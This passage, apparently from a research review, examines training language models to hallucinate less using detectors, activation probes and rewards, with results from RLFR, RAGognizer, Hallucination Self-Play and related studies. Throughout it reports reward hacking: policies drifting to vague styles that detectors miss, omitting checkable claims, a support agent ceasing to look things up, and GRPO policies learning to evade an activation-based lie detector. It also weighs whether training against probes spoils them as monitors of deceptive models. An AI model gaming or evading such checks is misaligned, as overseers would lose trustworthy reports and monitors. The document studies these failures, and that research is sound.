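where s − λ is again kept between 0.1 and 0.95. The weight λ starts at zero, and at each step it changes by 0.2 times the difference between the actual share of retractions and 0.4. If 60% of attempts are retractions, for instance, λ rises by 0.04. Once it reaches 0.2, a retraction with a score of 0.8 earns 0.39, less than a correction with a score of 0.5.

The constraint had a large effect. After 60 training steps, the policy correctly retracted 50% of the rightly flagged claims and fixed 3%. By step 96 it retracted 21% and fixed 10%, and by the final step, 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The total share resolved was about the same at the end as at step 60, but far more of the claims had a correct replacement.

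Like standard GRPO, RLFR subtracts the group's average reward, but it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. This keeps small random differences in score among 32 equally good attempts from becoming large advantages.

### The frozen copy

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, training might alter those activations until bad attempts received good scores. With the frozen copy, the policy can only change its score by changing what it writes.

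The policy could still learn wording that fools the probes. The legibility and relevance checks and a small KL penalty are meant to make this harder. But Goodfire replaced the penalty's reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty limits gradual drift less than it would if the reference were always the starting model.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

Goodfire reports that RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. The 58% reduction is for the full system, in which the probes keep running after training, the policy makes 32 attempts at each flagged claim, and its corrections and retractions stay in the answer. The system first takes a majority vote of the 32 attempts on whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then picks the attempt with the highest probe score among those that took the winning action.

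The averages over three runs show where the reduction comes from:

| Stage | Hallucinated claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections and retractions left in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting claims as fixed or withdrawn | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points come from the policy's ordinary answers. The largest part comes from the effect of earlier corrections on the rest of the answer. Goodfire suggests that a model is less likely to build on an error it has just corrected, and that having its own corrections in context makes it more careful in general. The last row subtracts about 3.1 resolved claims per answer and adds back 0.9 sound claims that the system wrongly corrected or withdrew.

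Much of this reduction doesn't require reinforcement learning. These are the results for other versions of the system:

| Model | Corrections left in the text? | Attempts per claim | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | Yes | 1 | 31% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on the reward probes' data | Yes | – | 39% |
| RLFR | No | 1 | 31% |
| RLFR | Yes | 1 | 57% |
| RLFR | Yes | 32 | 58% |

Running the probes on Gemma without further training gave more than half of the headline reduction in hallucinations, and making 32 attempts instead of one added little. Reinforcement learning contributed about 26 points. Supervised fine-tuning contributed only 8 and did not make the policy's ordinary answers more accurate, although Goodfire evaluated the fine-tuned version only once.

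A developer who wants the full reduction therefore has to run the probes on every answer, which gives up one advantage of training over filtering. The extra computation is modest, but corrected false claims stay in the text, each followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". This happens about six times in an average answer. Some corrections that Gemini labeled "fixed" are also less informative than the label suggests. In one, the policy replaced an invented 2010 study with a general remark that numerous studies support the point.

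### Missed errors and false alarms

With corrections left in the text, the monitoring probes flagged hallucinated claims with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. The policy failed to resolve 42% of the hallucinated claims they caught, so the system fixed or correctly withdrew about a third of all the hallucinated claims in its answers.

False alarms were rare, at roughly one per answer, but RLFR made the policy worse at handling them. Untrained Gemma kept 29% to 43% of the sound claims that the probes wrongly flagged, while the trained policy kept almost none. Maintaining a claim earns a reward of 0 and any legible and specific correction earns at least 0.1, so the policy learned to treat every flag as correct.

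A mistaken intervention can ruin an answer. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected an error about the facts, then said it knew of no such case. It kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just said. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way, usually after a mistaken intervention near the start. Goodfire expects a stronger model, trained with the corrections left in its answers, to avoid the problem.

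### Effects on length and other abilities

RLFR reduced hallucinated claims with little change in the total number of claims per answer. Without the inserted corrections, the trained policy's answers contained 63.4 claims each, compared with 63.6 for the untrained model. With the corrections left in, the number fell to 59.1, too small a change to explain the drop in hallucinated claims. When Gemini compared ordinary answers from the two models, it rated the trained policy's better 50.9% of the time, which is effectively a tie.

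Goodfire also ran ten standard benchmarks before and after training:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| PIQA | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| GPQA | 26.3 | 27.3 |

The only sizable drop is two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With about 14,000 questions in the test, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and it deserves a closer look because the method is meant to improve factual answers. The other results are reassuring, but those tests are not very sensitive. On MATH, Goodfire's setup measured 23.3 for the model before this training, while Google reports 83.8, so the setup may not capture much of what the model can do.

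### How much cheaper the probes are

Goodfire estimates that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, for 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each. Grading the same attempts using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, assuming one search for each of the 32,768 attempts per step and a price of $35 per thousand searches. That total excludes Gemini's other charges.

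The ratio is about 90 to 1, but the lower figure excludes the cost of the labels used to train the reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 attempts to produce those labels. At the same price per search, this adds roughly $23,000 and reduces the saving on a first run to roughly 13-fold. Later runs can reuse the probes. The comparison also assumes that a search-equipped judge would need as many training steps, although its more accurate grades might let the policy learn faster.

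### Whether training spoils the probe

Many AI safety researchers object to this kind of training because they want to use probes to check whether a model is deceptive or otherwise unsafe. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's essay about its plans, argues that optimizing against any method of reading a model's internals eventually degrades that method. A comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* adds that such methods should serve as a held-out test, which developers can trust because they never trained on it. The post itself defends this research as a normal area of safety work. Its author is unsure whether using the technique on frontier models would be good overall, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

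Goodfire's results give some evidence that the probes still worked after training. The monitoring probes caught about 62% of hallucinated claims in the untrained model's ordinary answers and 61% in the trained policy's. The researchers tested the reward probes by using them to choose among the trained policy's attempts, reading activations from either the policy or the frozen copy. The chosen attempts resolved 55% of correctly flagged claims in both cases.

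The first result has little bearing on the objection, because the monitoring probes only selected the claims to work on, and the policy got no reward for evading them. The second is more relevant, but if the policy had found wording that fooled the probes, it would probably have fooled them whichever activations they read. The best evidence that the policy didn't find such wording is that success as graded by Gemini rose during training, from 17% to 52% with one attempt per claim. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so any mistake it makes consistently would affect both the reward and the evaluation. Goodfire's researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate. They also trained only one model, for 360 steps, and acknowledge that longer training might change the outcome.

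*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, an essay by a researcher at the group Aether, defends RLFR while accepting part of the objection. In standard reinforcement learning, the probe's score only makes a piece of text more or less likely. No gradient passes through the probe, so training doesn't directly teach the model to write the same text with different activations. Activations can still drift as a side effect, which the frozen copy guards against. The essay also suggests that RLFR had an easy task, because a model can learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Where honest behavior is harder to find, evading the probe may be an easier way to get a high reward. The essay's main condition for such training is that developers keep other measures, unrelated to the reward, to check the result.

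*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) suggests why old probes can keep working. It followed a fixed set of internal features through ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO and found small, gradual changes, concentrated in about ten features and largest in the late layers. If Gemma changes in the same way, RLFR's reward probes may have avoided the largest changes, because they read layers 20 and 30 of its 48.

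*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a question's answer can be derived. In ten runs where the policy's behavior collapsed, a probe fitted to the starting model still separated derivable from underivable cases well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But its scores had shifted so far that the average underivable case fell on the "derivable" side of the original cutoff. Developers who keep using a probe after training should therefore recheck its threshold, even if it still ranks cases well.

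Goodfire has since reproduced RLFR on Silico, its own training platform, but no independent group appears to have done so. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested the same idea in robotics, with rewards based on the internal features of a robot-control model. Selecting actions by these features raised the internal reward considerably but did not make the robot more successful. Features that only correlate with success are a weaker basis for a reward than probes trained on graded outcomes, which RLFR used.

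### Training the detector and the model together

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, also use activations to reduce hallucinations, but without a reward. They attach a small detection network to a middle layer of a chat model and train both at once on answers in which Gemini 2.5 Flash has marked the hallucinated tokens. The training minimizes a sum of two losses:

L = L_text + λ · L_detect

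The first is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second is high when the detector mislabels a token, and λ is 1. Unlike in RLFR, the gradient passes through the detector into the chat model, so training changes the model's activations directly.

RAGognizer's training incentive differs from the one that worries critics of RLFR. RLFR's policy earns more reward when the probe scores its attempts highly, whether or not they deserve it. RAGognizer's loss falls only when the detector's output matches the labels, so training pushes the model to make its hallucinations easier to detect.

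The training questions concern facts that appeared on Wikipedia after the models' training data ended, and about half come without the document needed to answer them. For Llama-2-7B, the older model, the share of answers that contained a hallucination fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, and refusals rose from 23% to 45%, close to the ideal 50%. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that contained a hallucination fell only from 5.6% to 3.6%.

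The reason this works is less clear. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on reference answers without a detector lowered its hallucination rate only to 43.8%, and Ridder and colleagues attribute the difference to better separation between grounded and hallucinated tokens in the activations. But the version trained with the detector apparently learned from annotated model answers instead of reference answers. A run on the annotated answers with λ set to zero would show how much the detector contributes. The researchers tested only single-turn question answering and did not measure the effect on other abilities.

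## How detector errors change what the policy learns

All of these rewards use a detector's verdict in place of the truth, and the verdict is sometimes wrong. Some mistakes only slow training, while others make the policy worse as its reward goes up. Which happens depends mostly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### The expected share of flagged claims

Let h be the policy's hallucination rate, the share of its claims that are hallucinated. The detector flags a share t of those claims (its true-positive rate) and a share f of the sound ones (its false-positive rate). The hallucinated claims it flags make up ht of all claims, and the sound claims it flags make up (1 − h)f. The expected share of flagged claims is their sum:

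q = ht + (1 − h)f = f + h(t − f)

If a detector's error rates are the same for everything the policy writes, the share of claims it flags rises linearly with the hallucination rate. Suppose it flags 90% of hallucinated claims and 5% of other claims. It then flags 13.5% of the claims in a style of answer with a 10% hallucination rate, and 22% in a style with a 20% rate. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8.5, because the detector's two flagging rates differ by 0.85. If it caught only 40% of hallucinated claims, the difference would shrink to 3.5 points. The style with fewer hallucinations still gets a higher reward on average, as long as the detector flags hallucinated claims at a higher rate than other claims.

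Now suppose that t depends on the style. One style gives exact names and dates, and the detector catches 90% of its errors. The other is vaguer, and the detector catches only 40%. The false-positive rate is 0.05 for both:

| Style | Hallucination rate | True-positive rate | Share of claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 0.9 | 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 13.5% |
| Vague | 20% | 0.4 | 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 12.0% |

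The vague style earns the higher reward despite having twice as many hallucinations. If the reward is the share of claims that pass the detector, switching from exact to vague answers raises the policy's reward from 0.865 to 0.88 while lowering its true precision from 90% to 80%. The vague style earns more whenever the detector catches fewer than 47.5% of that style's hallucinations. Training still discourages hallucinations within each style, because the detector flags them more often than correct claims in both, but it also moves the policy toward the less accurate style.

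False alarms can have the same effect. If the detector caught 90% of errors in both styles but wrongly flagged 15% of the correct claims in the exact style, perhaps because obscure names are hard to look up, it would flag 22.5% of the exact claims and 22% of the vague ones.

Real detectors do vary in this way, as Niwa and colleagues found when they compared direct answers with side details.

The formula can also be turned around to estimate the hallucination rate from the flag rate:

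h = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose training on the exact style lowers the flag rate from 13.5% to 7%. If t is still 0.9, the hallucination rate has fallen from 10% to 2.4%. If the policy has drifted toward claims on which t is only 0.3, the hallucination rate has fallen only to 8%. A developer can't distinguish these cases from the flag rate alone, and so has to measure t again on the trained policy's answers.

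### Errors that follow no pattern

Much of the research on this problem is about verifiers, which mark answers to programming or mathematics problems as right or wrong. In that research, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which corresponds to a hallucination that a detector misses.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a constant error rate affects GRPO. Let p be the share of wrong answers that the policy gives to a prompt, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate. With J = t − f, their model gives

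dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero. If J is zero, the policy drifts without learning, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. As long as J stays positive, a noisier verifier slows learning but doesn't change the final result, which the paper describes as "rate, not fate". Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

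In this model, false alarms do most of their harm late in training. The error rate p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes rejects one. With false alarms, cutting p tenfold therefore takes ten times as many steps, rather than about three times as many. By that stage nearly every answer is right, and most of the differences in reward within a group come from false alarms.

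Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, flipped some of the test results at random, and scored the trained models with correct results. When they flipped all the results for a group of answers at once, with a probability of up to 20%, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached with clean rewards. At 30% it was two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% the average score dropped substantially.

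Flipping the whole group is a mild form of noise, though. It reverses every advantage in that group and leaves the other groups intact, so the average signal is 1 − 2 × (error rate) times the clean one. A hallucination detector is more likely to misjudge single answers. If it does so 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong score. In the experiment, this kind of noise did more damage at the same rate:

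| Reward for Qwen3-8B | Best score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No training | 48.7 |
| Correct test results | 90.0 |
| 10% noise, whole groups flipped | 89.1 |
| 10% noise, single answers flipped | 86.4 |
| 10% noise, single test results flipped | 85.4 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 87.1 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 70.4 |

The last two rows come from language models that read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test. They are the closest match to an LLM judge of hallucination, and training with the smaller one lost about half of the possible improvement. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge once, and the judges differed in both the rate and the pattern of their errors, so the cause of the gap between them is unclear.

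Unlike the errors detectors usually make, the artificial noise also changed at random each time a problem came up, so no way of writing a program could reliably produce a mistake in its favor.

### Errors that the policy can find

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifier errors that follow a rule. The verifier accepted wrong answers whenever a trigger, such as the word "Certainly", was present. With some triggers the policy stopped improving at a mediocre level, and with others, including the word "python", its performance collapsed.

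When the "python" trigger was reduced to working only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy ignored the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This is probably because a trigger that always works gets as much reward as a correct answer and is easier to produce, while one that works half the time gets only half as much on average. Training then favors correct answers, provided the policy sometimes produces them.

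*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review of this research, reaches a similar conclusion, that the harm depends less on the verifier's error rate than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly delay learning. Systematic errors gradually lower accuracy or do limited damage if the policy can't trigger them, but cause plateaus or collapse if it can exploit them. The review also qualifies the "rate, not fate" claim. With a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors lower the final result too, by an amount that varies a lot between models. It describes the evidence as strong in a few settings and thin elsewhere.

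At the same J, missed errors generally do more harm than false alarms. A developer may have set a detector's cutoff high because users of a filter often complain about false alarms, but that cutoff may be too lenient when the detector is used as a reward. In the first style example, false alarms were rare, but the ranking was still wrong because the detector had a low true-positive rate on vague claims.

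An average can also hide the problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks, using ordinary test suites with natural gaps. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common during training. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the gaps went to programs with real bugs, even though the average result stayed within the limit the researchers had set in advance. The buggy programs were concentrated on tasks that a developer could have identified beforehand by analyzing the tests. The equivalent for a hallucination reward is to report the detector's accuracy separately for each type of content, such as names, dates, figures and hedged claims.

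### Over-optimization

In the style example, the reward rises as the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard way of studying it. Researchers treat one reward model as the ground truth, use it to label a set of answers, and train a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimize the policy against the proxy and track the policy's score from the first model. That score rises at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and then levels off or falls.

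A developer would like to know in advance where the peak lies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of data behind the proxy. If the proxy learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the improvement in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K})

The reasoning is similar to that for picking the best of many random draws. If answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of N answers is at most about s · √(2 log N) above average. That is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand answers and 5.3 for a million. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so training on them can't lead the policy to produce anything much better than the best of those answers. Beyond that point, moving the policy farther from the starting model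 only fits it to the proxy's mistakes.

In practice, the KL budget K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3, however many the developer started with. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the truth, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

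This is the closest theory comes to a stopping rule, but it fits hallucination detectors imperfectly. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not run GRPO. The theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so it doesn't account for a detector that misjudges a whole style of answer. A larger training set doesn't help with that error if it contains no answers in that style. Web-search detectors such as VeriScore don't learn from comparisons, and their errors come partly from what the search engine returns.

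### Rewarded falsehoods stay with the model

When a detector misses a hallucination, the policy avoids a penalty, and if the answer scores above its group's average, training makes the false statement itself more likely. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) measured how much of this false content the model retains.

In one study, researchers used GRPO to train six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two sets, one covering general knowledge and the other covering articles and short books the models had just learned. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a response could earn it even if its reasoning contained false statements. Roughly a quarter to a half of the reasoning sentences did. The researchers turned false statements from rewarded responses into multiple-choice questions, each offering the false statement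 and three invented alternatives. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that had rewarded it.

After falsehoods were rewarded, the models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.17 points for falsehoods that the same models had produced on questions outside the training set. All six models showed the effect on both sets of questions. The falsehoods also became more probable as text, and a second pass through the training data did not erase them.

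In the general-knowledge set, the models retained false claims they had retracted later in their reasoning as strongly as those they had not retracted. Because basic GRPO credits the whole response, rewarding a correction also reinforces the mistake that came before it. This is a reason to apply the reward for a correction only to the added text, as RLFR does.

The models also rejected the falsehoods less often. On questions where the researchers had replaced one alternative with "None of the above", the rate at which the models correctly chose it fell by 7.23 percentage points on average. The largest drop was in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 41.6% to 24.0%. A model trained this way may therefore abstain less on the questions where it has invented something.

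The effect was strongest for hard questions. A likely reason is that GRPO gives each rewarded answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded. If a share m of the answers in a group gets the reward and the rest get nothing, each rewarded answer has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m). In a group of eight, this is 2.65 when one answer is rewarded and 0.38 when seven are.

The same arithmetic applies to an all-or-nothing hallucination reward. Suppose a policy generates a group of eight answers about an unfamiliar subject, and all eight are false. A detector that catches 80% of false answers, with independent mistakes, will miss at least one in 83% of such groups. If it misses exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The detector's mistakes therefore have the most influence on subjects where the model is least accurate.

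Atmakuru and Goyal did not use a hallucination detector as the reward. Their experiment shows what happens to falsehoods that a reward does not take into account, and it applies only by analogy to falsehoods that a detector misses. Choosing a false option in a test is also easier than producing it unprompted. However, the comparison with unrewarded falsehoods makes it unlikely that general changes during training explain the result.

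A KL penalty with a commonly used coefficient of 0.001 barely helped, reducing the average increase on the books and articles by half a point. The penalty measures overall drift, and one false fact takes up very little of a model's total output, so learning one barely increases the penalty. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would address the problem more directly. But penalizing every false statement in the reasoning might also discourage a model from trying out ideas and correcting them, and it is unclear how the detector should score a claim that the model withdraws.

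### Exploits found in training and the remedies tried

In MARCH, one model writes an answer, breaks it into questions and checks those questions against the documents. Li and colleagues found that the average number of questions per answer fell steadily during training. Because the reward penalizes any mismatch, an answer with fewer questions has fewer chances to fail. The decline was steeper when they trained the checking role along with the writing role.

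Their remedy was to instruct the model in the prompt to propose at least k questions (for example, k = 3). The number of questions then stayed higher and more stable, but Li and colleagues report only this count, not how the change affected hallucination rates or the content of the answers.

They attribute the decline to the question-writing role leaving out risky claims. That may be only part of the explanation, because the training update covers the answers and the checks but not the questions. The questions ask only about numbers, so the policy could also have learned to write answers with fewer numbers in them. In that case, requiring a minimum number of questions would not fix the cause, because the model could ask about whatever harmless numbers remained and the answers would still be less informative. Counting the numbers in the answers would show which explanation is right.

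Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, found two exploits in a different setup, where they train a detector against a generator, a model meant to write hallucinations that are hard to detect. The generator gets a higher reward when the detector fails to flag its answer. In one exploit, the generator soon began writing correct answers, since those are the least likely to be flagged. Because the system labels everything the generator writes as hallucinated, these answers would have trained the detector to flag correct claims.

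The remedy was a pair of gates. The generator could earn a reward only if its answer left out the known correct answer, or named a person, place or other entity found in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then turned to refusals and vague replies, which contain no right answer and no hallucination either. Yang and colleagues gave those a reward of −1. They compared versions with and without each safeguard on 500 questions, and checked ten answers from each version by hand:

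| Safeguards | Real hallucinations, of 10 checked | Average reward | Answers with a positive reward, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and penalty | 9 | 0.288 | 91 |
| Gates only | 7 | 0.333 | 277 |
| Penalty only | 0 | 1.000 | 500 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.000 | 500 |

The version with a perfect average reward produced no hallucinations. Ten answers are too few to separate 90% from 70%, but the drop to zero is clear. The published formula can't give more than 0.9 when it samples the detector ten times, so the versions without gates probably differed in some other way too.

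A reward model can also favor false claims without anyone intending it. Naboulsi trained a preference model on superficial features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works exist. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, although those models fabricate far more citations. When Naboulsi held the number of citations fixed, the results showed that the preference was for quantity. A judge that counts sources without looking them up would reward fabrication in the same way. Looking them up helps at least with citations of nonexistent works, as the penalty for unretrieved citations in InternReviewer showed.

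Policies have also reduced flags by saying less or adding irrelevant facts, and one customer-support agent did so by no longer looking things up. A policy can learn these behaviors without representing the detector at all, because training only has to make higher-scoring answers more common.

### Detector accuracy, KL penalties and honesty

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when training with an imperfect detector leads to honest answers. Its dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to a question about information in the prompt. A lie detector that reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps label the replies. The scores deliberately favor undetected lies, with 1 for a truthful reply, −1 for a detected lie, and 2 for an undetected lie.

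An accurate detector was the first of three conditions that favored honesty. When the detector caught 95% of lies, GRPO produced a policy that lied in 8% of its replies, as classified by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels only 91% of the time, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true-positive rate above 90% on the kind of answers the policy will give.

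With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, increasing the KL penalty toward an honest starting model reduced the share of deceptive replies toward zero. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90%. When trained offline with direct preference optimization, the policy lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies. Under weaker conditions, some policies trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector.

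If the detector caught a fraction t of lies and missed the rest at random, a lie would earn 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. Telling the truth earns 1, so honesty would earn more whenever t was above one third. In practice, GRPO needed a much higher detection rate, probably because the misses weren't random and the policy could learn which lies the detector would miss, as in the style example.

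Hallucination detectors mostly fall well short of 90%, as the tests of fact-checkers and span detectors showed. Training with them can still work. An ordinary hallucination reward gives no bonus for an undetected falsehood, and several of the methods already described improved on measures that didn't come from the training detector. But the detectors' shortfall makes the other two conditions more important, and both have drawbacks. A strong KL penalty limits how much the policy can improve, and offline training gives up fresh feedback on the policy's own answers. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong penalties are practical for the largest models, because recent training methods for reasoning models use ever weaker ones.

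### Keeping a detector reliable

One option is to retrain the detector on answers it gets wrong. *Hallucination Self-Play* does this in rounds, training a generator to write hallucinations that are harder to detect and then training the detector on them. Yang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B and tested the detector on RAGTruth, where the task is to classify answers as containing a hallucination or not. Three rounds raised its recall from 63.1% to 72.4%, while its precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%. Its F1 rose from 70.1 to 74.3, close to GPT-4o's 74.5.

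To see whether the generator really had to change, they repeated the experiment with one that stayed fixed. These are average macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-4B on a collection of 11 test sets:

| Generator | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained each round | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The fixed generator was nearly as useful at first but harmful in the second round. Repeatedly retraining a detector on the same kind of mistake can therefore make it worse at detecting all other kinds.

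Self-play gives the generator no reward for a hallucination that the detector misses in all ten attempts, since the answer might be correct or the error too hard to learn from. The method therefore concentrates on errors that the detector sometimes catches and neglects those it always misses, which would bring a chat model the most reward in training. The generator also writes falsehoods on request, and these may differ from the ones a chat model produces by accident. Yang and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy but did not train a chat model with it, so whether the improved detector is harder to exploit remains untested.

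A second detector that isn't used in training can reveal when the policy is drifting toward errors the training detector misses. It doesn't need to be more accurate, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a policy moves from the exact style to the vague one, and the second detector has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on both styles. The training detector's flag rate falls from 13.5% to 12%, while the second detector's rises from 12.5% to 20%. When one rate falls while the other rises like this, the policy is probably exploiting the training detector.

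Cundy and Gleave recommend checking the policy with a second detector, and many studies, including *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use different models to judge their final results. These evaluations come after training, though, and none tested whether a second detector gives a warning early enough to prevent damage. The second detector also loses some of its independence if developers use it to choose between training runs or checkpoints, because they will then favor policies that happen to benefit from its mistakes.

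The 50% trigger in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* suggests a related defense: picking one of several detectors at random for each answer. Exploiting a weakness in any single detector would then raise the reward only part of the time. This would not help against weaknesses that all the detectors share, and the idea still needs testing with real detectors because the experiment used an artificial trigger.

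Human audits are the most direct check, and they work best on claims that the detector did not flag. In the style example, 1.2% of the unflagged claims in the exact style are false, compared with 13.6% in the vague style. An auditor who checked 100 unflagged claims from each would find about one false claim in the exact style and 14 in the vague style. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, each sample would cost $750. Comparing flag rates instead would be misleading, because they differ by only 1.5 points and are lower for the vague style.

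Researchers have audited detectors, as Amatya and colleagues did with VeriScore, but usually on answers collected at a single point. Repeating a small audit at several stages of training would show whether t is falling.

Research on over-optimization supports early stopping, because if true quality peaks and then declines, training should end near the peak. The training reward keeps rising past that point, so deciding when to stop requires audits or a separate detector. Aouad and colleagues' formula roughly estimates how the budget should grow with the data, but it doesn't give an exact step at which to stop. Detector errors aren't always the cause of a late decline. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with correct test results, its score peaked at 65.8 and had fallen to 50.5 by the end of the run.

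## How far hallucination rates fall

Reports that a model hallucinates less can refer to several quantities, and the same change can look large by one measure and modest by another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a useful example because it applies several measures to the same answers. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let its models browse the web. A grader, itself a language model with web access, then listed the claims in each answer and marked minor and major errors. A chart from the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, compares two reasoning models (o3 and its successor, gpt-5-thinking) and two faster ones (GPT-4o and its successor, gpt-5-main):

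| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

### Shares, counts and reductions

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims (one minus precision) fell by 8.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 65%. The share of answers with a major error fell by 17.2 points, or 78%.

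The share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain errors cannot be calculated from each other. At gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% rate of wrong claims, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one if errors occurred at random. The published figure is only 4.8%, because it counts only major errors and probably also because errors cluster in a few answers.

A model can make fewer errors by saying less, but it then also makes fewer correct claims. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made 6% fewer correct claims, while wrong claims fell from about 1.1 per answer to 0.3, so little of the improvement came from brevity. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims, and wrong claims fell only from about 1.0 per answer to 0.6.

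According to Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts. This relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

The size of the fall depends just as much on which model is used for comparison. On the biography questions in FActScore, a public benchmark, o3 gets 24.2% of its claims wrong without browsing and gpt-5-thinking gets 3.7% wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. But the older GPT-4o gets 5.6% wrong, and its successor, gpt-5-main, does slightly worse at 6.9%. Much of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 on these questions therefore reflects o3's unusually high rate. Browsing lowers o3's rate on the same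 questions to 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

On short-answer questions, the hallucination rate depends on whether the denominator includes questions the model abstains on. Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 26% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and abstains on 52%, while o4-mini answers 75% wrongly and abstains on 1%. The gap is 49 points over all questions, but 22 points (54% against 76%) over only the questions each model tried to answer. The larger gpt-5-thinking improved much less on this test, answering 40% of all questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3.

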